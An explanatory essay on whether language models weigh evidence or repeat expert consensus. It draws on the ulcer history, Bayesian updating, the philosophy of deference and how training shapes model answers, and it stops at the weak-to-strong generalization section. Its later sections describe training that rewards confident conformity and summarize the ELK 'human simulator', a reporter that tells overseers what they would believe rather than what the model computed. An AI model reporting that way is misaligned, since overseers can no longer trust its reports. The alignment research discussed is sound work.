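# Whether AI models weigh evidence or repeat expert consensus

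## What it means for a model to defer or to weigh evidence

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes next, which it learned to do from an enormous body of writing. When a model answers a scientific question correctly, it may have weighed the evidence or repeated what specialists think. Usually nobody can tell which from the answer alone, because specialists are mostly right and the evidence mostly supports them. The difference matters when a question is new, or when specialists disagree or are mistaken.

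### Stomach ulcers in the mid-1980s

The history of peptic ulcers is a case whose outcome is known. These are sores in the lining of the stomach or of the duodenum, the part of the gut just below it. In 1982, according to the Nobel Assembly (2005), doctors considered stress and lifestyle the major causes. Gastroenterologists, the specialists in the digestive system, mostly blamed excess acid, as the philosopher Paul Thagard recounts in *Ulcers and Bacteria I* (1997). They had decent grounds, since drugs that suppress acid healed more than 90% of ulcers, against about 30% for a placebo, as Kimball Atwood notes on the medical blog Science-Based Medicine. The ulcers tended to come back once patients stopped the drug, which was a problem for the acid theory but did not refute it. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) shows that specialists in the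 first half of the twentieth century weighed several causes together, including inborn predisposition and anxiety, so the field had never simply chosen acid over bacteria.

In *Unidentified Curved Bacilli in the Stomach of Patients with Gastritis*, Marshall and Warren (1984), two doctors in Perth, described taking tissue samples from 100 patients to look for a spiral bacterium, later named *Helicobacter pylori*. They found it in 38 of 40 patients with active inflammation of the stomach lining and in 2 of 31 with no inflammation. All 13 patients with a duodenal ulcer carried it. They believed the bacterium probably helped cause ulcers, but wrote that a study of this kind could not prove it.

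Two language models in 1985, one that defers to gastroenterologists and one that weighs the evidence in published papers, would give the same answers to nearly everything a patient might want to know about the stomach. Both would answer that acid-suppressing drugs heal ulcers and that ulcers often return after treatment stops. But they would differ on what causes ulcers. The deferring model would answer that excess acid does, perhaps because of stress. The weighing model would answer that acid plays a part, but that a newly described bacterium may be the underlying cause. It would add that the evidence for this is thin, and that a trial could settle the question by killing the bacterium and checking whether the ulcers return.

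In 1985, a model that weighs evidence would have raised its probability that bacteria cause ulcers, but waited for better evidence before asserting it. *Ulcers and Bacteria II* (Thagard, 1997) calls the evidence at that time "meager". Even gastroenterologists who found the idea interesting were annoyed by conference talks that promoted it without careful experiments.

The two models' answers would have differed more a few years later. In 1988 Marshall and colleagues published a randomised trial in patients who had both a duodenal ulcer and the infection. Thagard reports that within twelve months ulcers returned in 84% of the patients who still carried the bacterium and 21% of those who had lost it. Critics replied that bismuth, one of the drugs in the trial, might heal ulcers in some other way. An Austrian team then ran a trial without bismuth. Ulcers returned in 85% of patients who took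 only an acid suppressor and 2% of those who also took antibiotics. The weighing model would have become more confident in the bacterial explanation after each trial, and somewhat less confident in between because of the bismuth objection. The deferring model would have changed its answer when specialists changed theirs. In the United States, that change can be roughly dated to February 1994, when an expert panel of the National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients. The Nobel Assembly now attributes more than 90% of duodenal ulcers and up to 80% of gastric ulcers to the bacterium.

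### Four terms

*Expert consensus* is the position that most qualified specialists on a question hold at a given time. The consensus on what causes ulcers changed between 1985 and 1995. In the mid-1980s it also depended on who counted as a specialist, because microbiologists accepted the bacterial hypothesis sooner than gastroenterologists did.

*Deference* means taking a position because experts hold it, without relying on one's own reading of the evidence. It is often sensible, because specialists have usually seen far more of the evidence than the people who consult them. Existing models do something like it. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) found that models followed an endorsed answer more readily as the endorser's stated expertise rose, and that they became more confident in a wrong answer when a high authority endorsed it.

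*Confident conformity* is narrower than deference, and worse. It means stating the consensus position with the same confidence whether the evidence behind it is strong or weak. A deferring model in 1985 could have said that most gastroenterologists blamed acid for ulcers and that nobody yet knew why some people produced too much of it. A confidently conforming model would have stated the acid theory as confidently as it would state that blood circulates.

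*Evidence-weighing* means judging how reliable and relevant each piece of evidence is, and changing one's belief by the amount it warrants. Expert opinion is also evidence, and often strong evidence, so a model that weighs evidence well will usually agree with the consensus.

### What an accuracy test measures

Setting the two kinds of model against the two states of the consensus gives four cells.

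| | Model defers | Model weighs the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Consensus right** | Correct answer | Correct answer, unless the model misreads the evidence |
| **Consensus wrong** | Repeats the experts' error | Doubts the consensus as far as the evidence warrants |

An ordinary accuracy test compares a model's replies with an answer key, which test-writers normally base on what experts agree on. The questions therefore come almost entirely from the top row, where deferring and weighing earn the same mark. A high score shows that the model is in the top row, but not which column it is in.

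Such tests mostly leave out the bottom row, and when they include it, they can penalize a model for weighing evidence. An examiner writing an answer key in 1985 would have given acid as the cause of most ulcers. The deferring model would have scored a point, while the weighing model might well have lost one for raising an unproven bacterium. Waiting until the experts correct themselves doesn't help, because the textbooks then carry the new answer and the question moves to the top row. Any current model can say that *H. pylori* causes most ulcers purely by deferring.

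The table has no column for a contrarian model, which rejects the consensus without weighing anything. Such a model can look brilliant on a bottom-row question. Suppose it always blamed bacteria when doctors blamed something else. It would have been right about ulcers decades early. It would also have agreed with the early twentieth-century psychiatrists who, according to Atwood's history in Science-Based Medicine, decided that bacteria caused "insanity" and had patients' teeth, tonsils and sometimes colons removed.

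Atwood also describes a harder case, that of John Lykoudis, a general practitioner in Greece. Lykoudis concluded in 1958 that ulcers were an infection, treated them with a mixture of antibiotics, and eventually claimed to have treated some 30,000 patients with nearly perfect results. He was right about the infection and quite possibly right about the treatment, but he never identified a bacterium, and his notes do not record how each patient fared. He had some evidence, so calling him a mere contrarian would be unfair, yet an outsider in 1966 had little way to tell him from a crank. Lykoudis saw this himself and asked the Greek authorities for a trial of 100 patients, half of them on his pills, but they refused.

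A test that uses only questions on which the experts turned out to be wrong is no better than one that uses only questions on which they were right, because a model that always contradicts the experts will do well on it without weighing any evidence. A test has to include both kinds of question, and it has to examine what changes the model's answer as well as the final answer.

### How developers train a language model

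Training has two stages. In the first, developers train the model on a very large quantity of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training, stresses that a model at this stage continues text rather than answering it. Given one quiz question, it may produce another, because quiz questions tend to come in lists. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) points out that the model also reproduces the patterns in its training data indiscriminately, including misinformation. A model's *prior knowledge* is what it has learned in training, as opposed to any material a user supplies with a question.

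The second stage, *post-training*, turns the predictor into a model that responds to instructions. Developers first train it to imitate good responses to example instructions. Next, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several of the model's responses to the same prompt, a second and usually smaller model learns to predict those rankings, and the developers adjust the language model to make responses with high predicted ratings more likely. Finally, the developers give the language model tasks whose results a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or code that must pass its tests, and reinforce the attempts that succeed.

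None of these steps directly tests whether the model judged any evidence. In 1985, no program could have checked an answer about the cause of ulcers, and a human rater would most likely have marked it against the textbook. This is one reason training favours consensus answers.

### How far a belief should move

"The amount the evidence warrants" has an exact meaning in probability theory. Bayes' rule gives it, most simply in terms of odds. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is then

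new odds = old odds × Bayes factor

where the *Bayes factor* is how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

In Perth, Marshall and Warren found the bacterium in 95% of actively inflamed stomachs (38 of 40) and about 6.5% of uninflamed ones (2 of 31), so finding it gives a Bayes factor of roughly 15 in favor of active inflammation. Suppose a patient's stomach lining is either actively inflamed or not inflamed at all, and a doctor puts the chance of inflammation at 20%. If a biopsy then shows the bacterium, odds of 1 to 4 become 15 to 4, a probability of 79%. A doctor who started at 1% would reach only about 13% after the same biopsy. Both doctors would have weighed the evidence correctly, though the second would still think inflammation unlikely. So a model that keeps to the consensus after reading a contrary study has not necessarily ignored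 the study.

That factor of 15 applies to whether a stomach is inflamed, not to whether the bacterium causes the inflammation or the ulcer. If the bacterium merely settled in stomachs that were already damaged, we would still expect to find it in nearly all the inflamed ones, so the 1984 counts do little to show whether it is a cause. The treatment trials do much more, because removing a harmless bacterium should not stop ulcers from returning. Most of the skill in weighing evidence is in recognizing which hypotheses a result can distinguish.

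Thagard doubts that anyone can put such numbers on the ulcer story as a whole, because he knows of no non-arbitrary way to set the starting probability or the likelihood of each finding. This is a serious difficulty for a historian, but less of one for someone testing a model, who can ask it for a probability before and after each piece of evidence and calculate the Bayes factor it has in effect applied. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) do this with biological hypotheses in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* They use the logarithm of the Bayes factor, called the *weight of evidence*, which is convenient because the weights of successive pieces of evidence add instead of multiplying.

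A single probability does not show how much evidence lies behind it. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Someone who has seen one head in two tosses and someone who has seen twenty in forty should both put the chance of heads at 50%. If the next toss comes up heads, the standard formula raises the first estimate to 60% and the second to about 51%. The nine language models that Li and colleagues tested handled this erratically. A run of 64 tosses should have counted as 64 new observations however it was presented, but it counted as 20 to 53 when the prompt listed the tosses one by one and as 9 to 151 when the prompt gave only the totals. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

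### Scoring stated probabilities

Researchers judge a model's stated probabilities on two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. A model is well *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often the claims turn out to be true, so about 70% of the claims it gives 70% should hold. It *discriminates* well if it ranks true hypotheses above false ones, whatever the exact probabilities. A model that gives every true hypothesis 20% and every false one 10% discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated.

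The *Brier score* combines the two. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Answering 50% to every claim scores 0.25, so a model that scores above 0.25 would have done better by always answering 50%.

A model that confidently repeats expert consensus can pass a calibration check. Suppose experts hold a hundred positions, of which ninety will survive. A model that gives every position a probability of 90% is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't distinguish the ten that will fail. Its Brier score is 0.09. A model that weighs the evidence might give eighty positions a probability of 100%, all of which survive, and the other twenty 50%, of which half survive. It is also perfectly calibrated, but it gets a better Brier score of 0.05, only because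 it identifies where the consensus is weak.

All three measures depend on knowing what turned out to be true. If the answer key records only what experts currently believe, the conforming model could assign 100% probability to every expert position and get a perfect score of zero.

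## When following the experts is the best use of the evidence

For most people, on most questions, deferring to experts is the best use they can make of the evidence, even though the deferring model does badly in the ulcer story.

1. Experts have seen more of the evidence than an outsider has.
2. Agreement among experts is therefore strong evidence in itself.
3. An outsider's own reading of the evidence is less reliable than theirs.
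4. So the outsider should adopt their view.

Two steps in the argument are weaker than they look, because how strongly agreement among experts supports a claim depends on how they came to agree, and the conclusion holds only if the outsider knows nothing relevant that the experts have missed.

### Why outsiders depend on experts

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists things he believes without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity physics is correct. A layman in this position has not done the research, could not do it, cannot judge its quality and may not even understand it. Hardwig argues that the belief can still be rational if the layman has good reasons to think that the expert has good reasons for it. Nobody has time to investigate everything, and a person who tried would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs than one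 who trusted specialists. A layman may think of a good objection, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether it is good. Hardwig does allow a layman to refuse to defer if he finds, for example, that the expert is biased or is covering for colleagues.

Specialists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, who searched more than two million photographs and found 47 events of the kind they wanted. Collecting the data took about 50 person-years, and one of the five groups that analyzed it spent another 60 person-years on roughly a third of the material. Many of the paper's authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in it.

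The experts in a field have collectively seen the evidence, but each has seen only a small part of it and trusts colleagues for the rest. The number of experts who agree is therefore a poor guide to how much evidence there is.

### What agreement among experts is worth

Hardwig does not count an expert's opinion as evidence for the claim itself, because the case for a claim gets no stronger when a layman discovers that an expert has the evidence. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) treats an expert's belief like any other observation, with its own Bayes factor. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a specialist's opinion based on a set of trials can stand in for all of them when someone has seen none, but adds little once that person has weighed them all.

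Suppose that ten experts, each of whom is right 70% of the time on a certain kind of yes-or-no question, all answer yes. An outsider starts at even odds. One expert's yes is 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, times as likely if the true answer is yes as if it is no, so after hearing the first expert the outsider should put the odds at 7 to 3. If the ten reached their views independently, each further yes multiplies the odds by 7/3 again, and the result is

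(7/3)¹⁰ ≈ 4,784

or 4,784 to 1, a probability of 99.98%. But suppose that the other nine simply copied the first. They would have repeated the first expert's yes whether or not it was true, so their nine answers have a Bayes factor of 1, and the odds stay at 7 to 3, or 70%.

Suppose a new study then finds a result that is 20 times as likely if the answer is no as if it is yes. In the independent case, the outsider divides 4,784 by 20 and still has odds of about 239 to 1 in the experts' favor. In the copying case, the odds fall from 7 to 3 to 7 to 60, a probability of about 10%, so the outsider should think that all ten experts are probably wrong. With three independent experts, the probability of yes after the study would be 39%, and with four it would be 60%, so it takes at least four to outweigh the study.

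Counting heads cannot separate these cases, so part of the skill of weighing evidence is judging how a consensus formed. Goldman's proof shows what to look for. When a second expert agrees with a first, the second opinion multiplies the odds by

P(second agrees, given that the first says yes and is right) / P(second agrees, given that the first says yes and is wrong)

A blind follower agrees with the first expert with probability 1 whether that expert is right or wrong, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the follower's opinion adds nothing. Someone who adopts the first expert's opinion 80% of the time, or 40%, also adds nothing if the rate is the same whether the first expert is right or wrong. A second opinion has value only if its holder would sometimes have caught the first expert's mistake, for example by running a separate experiment or checking the first expert's reasons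 for flaws.

Scientists seldom repeat one another's experiments, but looking for flaws in one another's work can also provide strong evidence. Suppose that each of the nine examined the first expert's case and would endorse a correct case 95% of the time and a mistaken one 50% of the time. Each endorsement then has a Bayes factor of 1.9. If the nine made their checks separately, their endorsements raise the odds from 7:3 to about 753:1, and the contrary study lowers them only to 38:1.

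An outsider usually does not know how the experts came to agree, and this uncertainty weakens the evidence more than one might expect. If each expert is right 70% of the time, and independence and copying seem equally likely beforehand, ten yeses give odds of only about 2.4 to 1, hardly better than if copying were certain. Even an outsider who began 99% sure that the experts were independent would end up with odds of only about 12 to 1. Ten independent experts would all be right less than 3% of the time, whereas copiers always agree, so unanimity is itself evidence of copying. In practice, though, experts are often unanimous because the question is easy and each of them is right far more than 70% of the time, so the agreement of all physiologists that blood circulates is no reason to doubt it.

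Most groups of experts fall somewhere between independence and copying. For estimates of a quantity, Clemen and Winkler worked out in 1985 how many independent experts a group of correlated ones is worth, a result that *Why Are Experts Correlated?* recounts. If J equally good experts make errors with a correlation of ρ between each pair, the number is

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.5, ten experts are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of experts is ever worth more than two.

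In *When experts disagree*, Coady argues that Goldman's principle about followers does not hold in general, and that its proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. Followers who choose carefully whom to follow do add evidence. If nine doctors each looked into the first doctor's record before adopting the diagnosis, their agreement is evidence about the first doctor, even though none of them examined the patient. Goldman's ratio can account for this, because careful followers are less likely to follow a doctor who is wrong. In practice, then, it helps to ask what the followers checked.

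A bias shared by a whole field is harder to correct for. Goldman suggests that researchers competing for funds may habitually exaggerate the strength of their findings, and an outsider who asks others in the field for a second opinion will hear the same exaggeration.

When experts disagree, Goldman lists five kinds of evidence an outsider can use: the arguments each side gives, the number of experts on each side, what other experts think of their competence, their interests, and their past record. The past record may be the best evidence, because an outsider can often check a prediction that only an expert could have made. For example, few people today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. Hardwig advises suspending judgment when even the best experts are split.

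### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Deference has an exact form in probability theory. According to Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, to treat someone as an expert on a subject is to follow the rule

P(H | the expert's probability for H is x) = x

for every claim H in that subject. If the weather forecaster's probability for rain is 60%, so is that of the person who defers. Elga points out that this takes two things on trust, the forecaster's information and the forecaster's judgment in drawing conclusions from it. Either can fail. A forecaster may have all the data and be drunk, or may be sober and lack a fact that the listener has.

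Elga's example of the missing fact is a listener who has been secretly seeding the clouds. The forecaster, unaware of this, puts the chance of rain at 5%. The listener should not adopt the 5%, but should not ignore the forecaster either. The right probability is the one that the forecaster would give after learning about the seeding:

P(H | the forecaster's probabilities are P′) = P′(H | X)

where X is the listener's extra information. Even this assumes that the forecaster's judgment is sound whatever the forecast, and Elga thinks such complete trust is rarely reasonable. On hearing that the forecaster confidently expects it to rain eggplants, a listener should conclude that something has happened to the forecaster.

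The simple rule also fails when experts are unsure of themselves, as Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues explain in *Deference Done Better* (2021). Let H be the claim that a particular set of probabilities is the right one to defer to. If we assume H, its probability is 100%, so the rule requires the expert who holds those probabilities to give H 100% as well. An expert who is unsure of their own probabilities gives H less than that, so the rule contradicts itself. Dorst and colleagues propose a looser standard, on which deferring to someone means preferring to base one's decisions on that person's probabilities rather than one's own.

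The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends the strongest version of the case for deference. Lackey (2018) explains this position in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* and then argues against it. For Zagzebski, an authority's belief replaces a person's own reasons. The person still has those reasons but no longer counts them, much as a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it does not also weigh the inconvenience of being late.

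Zagzebski's main argument, which she takes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, is that someone who is wrong more often than an authority will make fewer errors by deferring to it than by merely leaning toward its view. When a person who merely leans agrees with the authority, their error rate falls to the authority's, but when they overrule it, their error rate stays as high as before. She also cites experiments with a light that flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest. Rats choose green every time and are right 75% of the time, while people choose green about 75% of the time, which makes them right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

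Lackey answers that people could do as well as the rats without setting any reasons aside, by giving the authority so much weight that it always wins. They could do even better by following the authority except when they know it is wrong. Zagzebski accepts that a patient should not obey a physician who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour, because the patient trusts their belief that the dose is too high more than their belief that the physician is a good guide. But a patient can find the prescription absurd only by comparing it with everything else they know about pills, and Lackey thinks that comparison is already a way of weighing evidence. She thinks people should treat experts as jurors treat expert witnesses, considering their testimony along with the rest of the evidence. Philosophers call this the total evidence view.

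Zagzebski's side can fairly reply that anyone who could reliably pick out an authority's mistakes would not be its inferior on those questions, and that most people who think they have found such a mistake have not. Lackey herself describes a person who knows she is bad at recognizing sexist remarks and has a colleague who is good at it. If she weighs the colleague's opinion against her own impressions, she relies on the judgment she has reason to distrust. This is a strong reason to give one's own reading very little weight in such cases, but it does not justify a rule that the weight must always be zero. When one's own reading deserves no weight, weighing and replacement both give the expert's answer. The total evidence view therefore seems the better general account, with Zagzebski's as a special case.

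Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies the total evidence view to people who consult AI systems. Lange would have a person defer to a reliable system except in four situations:

- the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable authority disagrees;
- the person has independent evidence that the system has plausibly not considered.

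The list works equally well for a model deciding whether to defer to human experts.

### When the outsider has read the literature

Unlike Hardwig's layman, who cannot judge the research and may not understand it, a current language model can follow a technical paper and assess much of its merit. Goldman distinguishes a strong sense of "expert", which requires knowing many of the true answers in a field, from a weak sense, which requires only knowing the state of the evidence and what prominent researchers make of it. A model trained on a field's papers plausibly counts as an expert in the weak sense, and in more fields than any person could. This breadth is useful because specialists take a lot from neighboring fields on trust, and a model may be able to check a connection that nobody in either field has examined.

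Yet two people can both know the evidence thoroughly and reach opposite conclusions, so at least one of them has misjudged it. A model that has read the evidence has information, in Elga's sense, but may still judge it badly.

A model's information has gaps too. A model that has read the three and a half pages on those 47 events has not seen the photographs or sat in the meetings where the physicists argued about how to analyze them. Published conclusions can also depend on who paid for the work. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A model that only tallied conclusions would overrate the drugs in any area where companies pay for most of the research. A specialist in the area may already allow for this, and a model could learn to,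 but it won't necessarily do so just because it has read all the papers.

A model may also count the same evidence many times. Its prior knowledge includes clinical trials, reviews of those trials, and many textbooks and web pages that repeat the reviews. If it treats all of these as separate support, it is counting nine copiers as nine experts on a much larger scale. *To preempt or not to preempt* argues that neither always adding an authority's reasons to one's own nor always replacing one's own with them is a sound policy, and double counting is one good reason to be wary of always adding. For the same reason, a model's agreement with the experts may not confirm anything if it learned the position from their writings, unless it would have noticed had they been wrong.

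The best evidence that a model reads the literature better than specialists do would be a track record of the kind Goldman describes. It would have to come from questions where the model and the specialists disagreed and later evidence settled the answer.

### The lag of consensus behind evidence

A consensus reflects the evidence as it stood some time ago. Specialists have to read a new result, look for faults in it and often wait for somebody to repeat it. Then panels have to meet and authors have to revise textbooks. For ulcers, about six years passed between Marshall's 1988 trial and the American panel's recommendation. In a fast-moving field, a result can be out of date before this process ends. One of the 99 physicists told Hardwig that another group would probably have a considerably better technique within three years, and that the paper would no longer be of general interest within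 five. A model adds further delay because its training data stops at a certain date.

A reader can correct for the lag with Elga's rule for the cloud-seeder, by asking what the experts would think if they knew about the new result. Suppose they give a claim 90%, and a study appears with a Bayes factor of 20 against it. If they have not yet read the study, the odds fall from 9 to 1 to 9 to 20, which is a probability of 31%. If they have read it and still say 90%, their figure already includes the study, and a reader who divides the odds by 20 counts it twice. The calculation with the ten experts also assumed that they had formed their opinions before the study came out. A model therefore needs information about when the study appeared and when the experts last reconsidered their position.

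Some of the delay is useful. In the ulcer case, it left time for the Austrian trial, which answered the bismuth objection. A reader who accepted every striking result immediately would also accept the ones that later fail. While specialists are still testing a result, a reader should give it a smaller Bayes factor than its face value suggests. Once the tests are finished, the months or years before a committee meets or a new textbook edition appears are not evidence against the result. During that period, someone who can read the studies has the clearest advantage over someone who follows the guidelines.

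## How training leads models to state the consensus

A model could use that advantage only if its training had rewarded reading the studies over repeating the guidelines. Most training does not reward one over the other, and parts of it favor repeating the guidelines.

### From a 60/40 split to a firm answer

Suppose that 60% of the texts that discuss some question give answer A and 40% give answer B. While learning to predict text, a model incurs a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever came next. If it gives A a probability of p, its average penalty on this question is

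−0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.6. So a model that predicts text perfectly holds the same 60/40 split as its sources.

A 60/40 split between answers A and B can disappear when the model responds. Before choosing a continuation, the software that runs the model raises each option's probability to the power 1/T, where T is a setting called the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. At T = 1 the answer is A 60% of the time. At T = 0.1 it is A 98% of the time, and near T = 0 it is always A. A 95/5 split would then give the same reply, so a reader who sees A cannot tell whether the sources were divided or nearly unanimous. Text prediction alone can therefore lead a model to state the majority view with confidence.

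According to *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a low temperature forces sharper choices on political questions but doesn't remove the underlying uncertainty, which shows up as answers that vary with the prompt's wording. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) similarly argues that when models reason before answering, following a single low-temperature chain of reasoning gives an overconfident estimate, and sampling several chains reduces the problem. Post-training also seems to narrow the probabilities themselves. In *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025), changing the temperature and similar settings reduced the performance of post-trained models by less than 10%, compared with up to 31% for models without post-training. Even T = 1 may therefore not recover the original 60/40 after post-training.

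### Scattered errors and shared errors

When a model always gives the most likely answer, its answer is in effect the majority vote of the people who wrote its training text. If 101 writers each have a 60% chance of being right and err independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if 60% of them repeat the same mistake, the majority is always wrong, while a text picked at random would be right 40% of the time.

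Favoring the consensus can make a model better than the people it learned from. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained small language models on written records of online chess games, without showing them a board or the rules. Each model saw only games by players below a rating ceiling. Models with ceilings of 1000 and 1300 played at a rating of about 1500, but only at low temperature, where a model mostly picks its most probable moves. At a temperature of 1, a model that imitates perfectly plays like an average of its players, so it cannot beat the best of them. Lowering the temperature removes many of the blunders, because weak players blunder in different ways. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions.

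The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a 1000-rated player plays like a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that such slips don't explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. Moves in the 1500 data varied less, which fits this explanation without proving it. The researchers describe the effect of models surpassing their players as "just denoising of errors", not evidence of novel reasoning.

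In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested scattered and shared errors. The training text gave each mathematics problem twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that only copied frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) gave the correct solution 59% of the probability. When every error followed one consistent false rule, the figure was 49%, so training did not filter out the rule. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the models gave the false solution the higher probability in 72% of pairs, and at 80%, they did so in 90% of pairs.

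This is the closest measured counterpart to the 60/40 example, but it has limits. On the main set of problems, smaller models did not favor correct solutions even over random errors. Some probability did shift to the correct solution from one false rule, which was designed differently from the others, and Krestnikov cannot say why. The largest models in the study had about 3 billion parameters, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models.

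Text prediction can do better than a majority vote if knowledgeable people write more about a subject than ignorant people do. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed this with simulated experts who wrote about a fictional world. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made random errors about the rest, a model trained on their writing still answered more than 80% of questions correctly. Real misconceptions are often shared, though, so the paper also tested experts who wrote mainly about their own specialties. With enough of these experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate, even when each knew only 1% of the facts.

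A model trained this way learns a form of deference. It would have ranked the gastroenterologists' account of ulcers above folk remedies, which is an improvement, but gastroenterologists also wrote much of the available material on ulcers. The same researchers found a small effect beyond deference, in which models could sometimes combine a fact known to one expert with a fact known to another to answer a question that no single expert could. They did this 34% of the time, against 20% for a simple guessing strategy, and more than 60% of the time when they wrote out the intermediate step. However, the facts they combined were all undisputed.

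Predicting text might also reward tracking the truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) uses news articles in which annotators had labeled events as certainly true or certainly false. Two false events appeared in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. A model that detects one falsehood can therefore predict the next sentence better by raising the probability of another. This should help it discount unreliable sources, but it should help much less with a mistaken expert consensus, which appears in good textbooks among true statements.

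Any sense of truth a model acquires in this stage may also be unstable. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested saved versions of the same model on surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. From one version to the next, models switched abruptly between tracking what is true and what sounds true, while their scores on ordinary tests hardly changed.

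### Raters and answer keys

Human raters can reward only what looks right to them, and the mathematics of post-training can turn a modest majority of raters into near-certainty. In the usual formulation, the difference between the predicted ratings of two responses is the log odds that a rater prefers one to the other. If 70% of raters prefer A to B, the difference is log(7/3). The language model also incurs a penalty of strength β for drifting from its earlier behavior, and the best it can do is

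new odds of A = old odds × (7/3)^(1/β)

With β = 0.1, the multiplier is (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,784. Ten independent experts who all say yes would give the same multiplier, but here 30% of the raters disagreed. Actual training stops short of this optimum, and raters may prefer an answer that admits the disagreement, so the calculation shows the direction in which training pushes a model but doesn't measure the effect in practice.

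Answer keys have a similar limitation, and *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is one example. It contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. The best model tested, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models were generally less truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 answered that you would have seven years of bad luck, while smaller versions answered that the mirror would shatter or that you could no longer see anything in it. The larger models did better when the researchers changed a few words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, so they had most likely learned the superstitions along with everything else.

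The researchers wrote the reference answers and gave a supporting source for each, often a Wikipedia page. They describe their standard of truth as close to that of scientific articles or Wikipedia. One outside checker disagreed with 7% of a sample of the answers. A second outsider answered questions independently, and the researchers marked 6% of those answers as false. They suspect that some of these disagreements were the outsiders' mistakes. Their method is reasonable for questions about superstitions, such as whether breaking a mirror brings bad luck. However, the resulting test can distinguish people who believe popular myths from people who accept what reliable sources say, but not a truthful model from one that only repeats those sources.

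Models that developers had post-trained or connected to a search engine soon did better on the test, as one would expect if post-training moves a model from popular opinion toward accepted sources. Lin and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-3 to predict their own verdicts, and it agreed with them on 90–96% of answers. A developer who used such a judge to reward a model would be training it to satisfy the people who wrote the answer key, even where they were wrong.

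Later tests have harder questions, but someone still has to supply a fixed answer key. The answers in GPQA, a widely used set of graduate-level science questions, come from the specialists who wrote the questions. Its strictest subset consists of questions that other specialists answered the same way. This helps keep wrong answers out of the key, but it also excludes questions on which specialists disagree.

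### Two reporters that earn the same reward

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond to describe the general problem.

1. A predictor receives camera images and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. To predict well, it has to work out what will happen in the room, including whether a thief will tamper with the camera.
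2. Developers add a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"
3. They train the reporter on simple scenes, in which people can see what happened and label the right answer.
4. They then rely on it in scenes too complicated for people to judge.

The developers hope to get a *direct translator*, which converts what the predictor has computed into an answer. They might instead get a *human simulator*, which answers with what a person watching the video would believe. Both give the same answers in the simple scenes, so they incur the same penalty, which does not steer training toward either one. If a thief makes the camera show the diamond after it is gone, the direct translator answers that it is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there.

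Mistakes by the people who label the scenes make training favor the human simulator even more. If they mislabel 20 scenes out of 1,000, the direct translator is marked wrong 20 times and the human simulator never is.

For a model that answers scientific questions, the published evidence corresponds to the predictor's calculations, and the specialist corresponds to the person watching the video. The 1985 model that defers to experts is a human simulator because it gives the answer a gastroenterologist would give.

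The argument shows only that such training does not rule out a human simulator, not that it produces one. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that a model would more naturally learn direct translation. But the obvious remedies have loopholes that are hard to close. One proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* is to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations a person would consider possible. Similarly, rewarding a scientific model for disagreeing with specialists might produce a contrarian.

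### Strong models that learn from weaker ones

Whether a capable model copies the flaws in its training labels is something researchers can measure. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples imperfectly, and trained a much stronger model on those labels. They compared the result with the same strong model trained on correct labels, which they called the ceiling:

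gap recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score)

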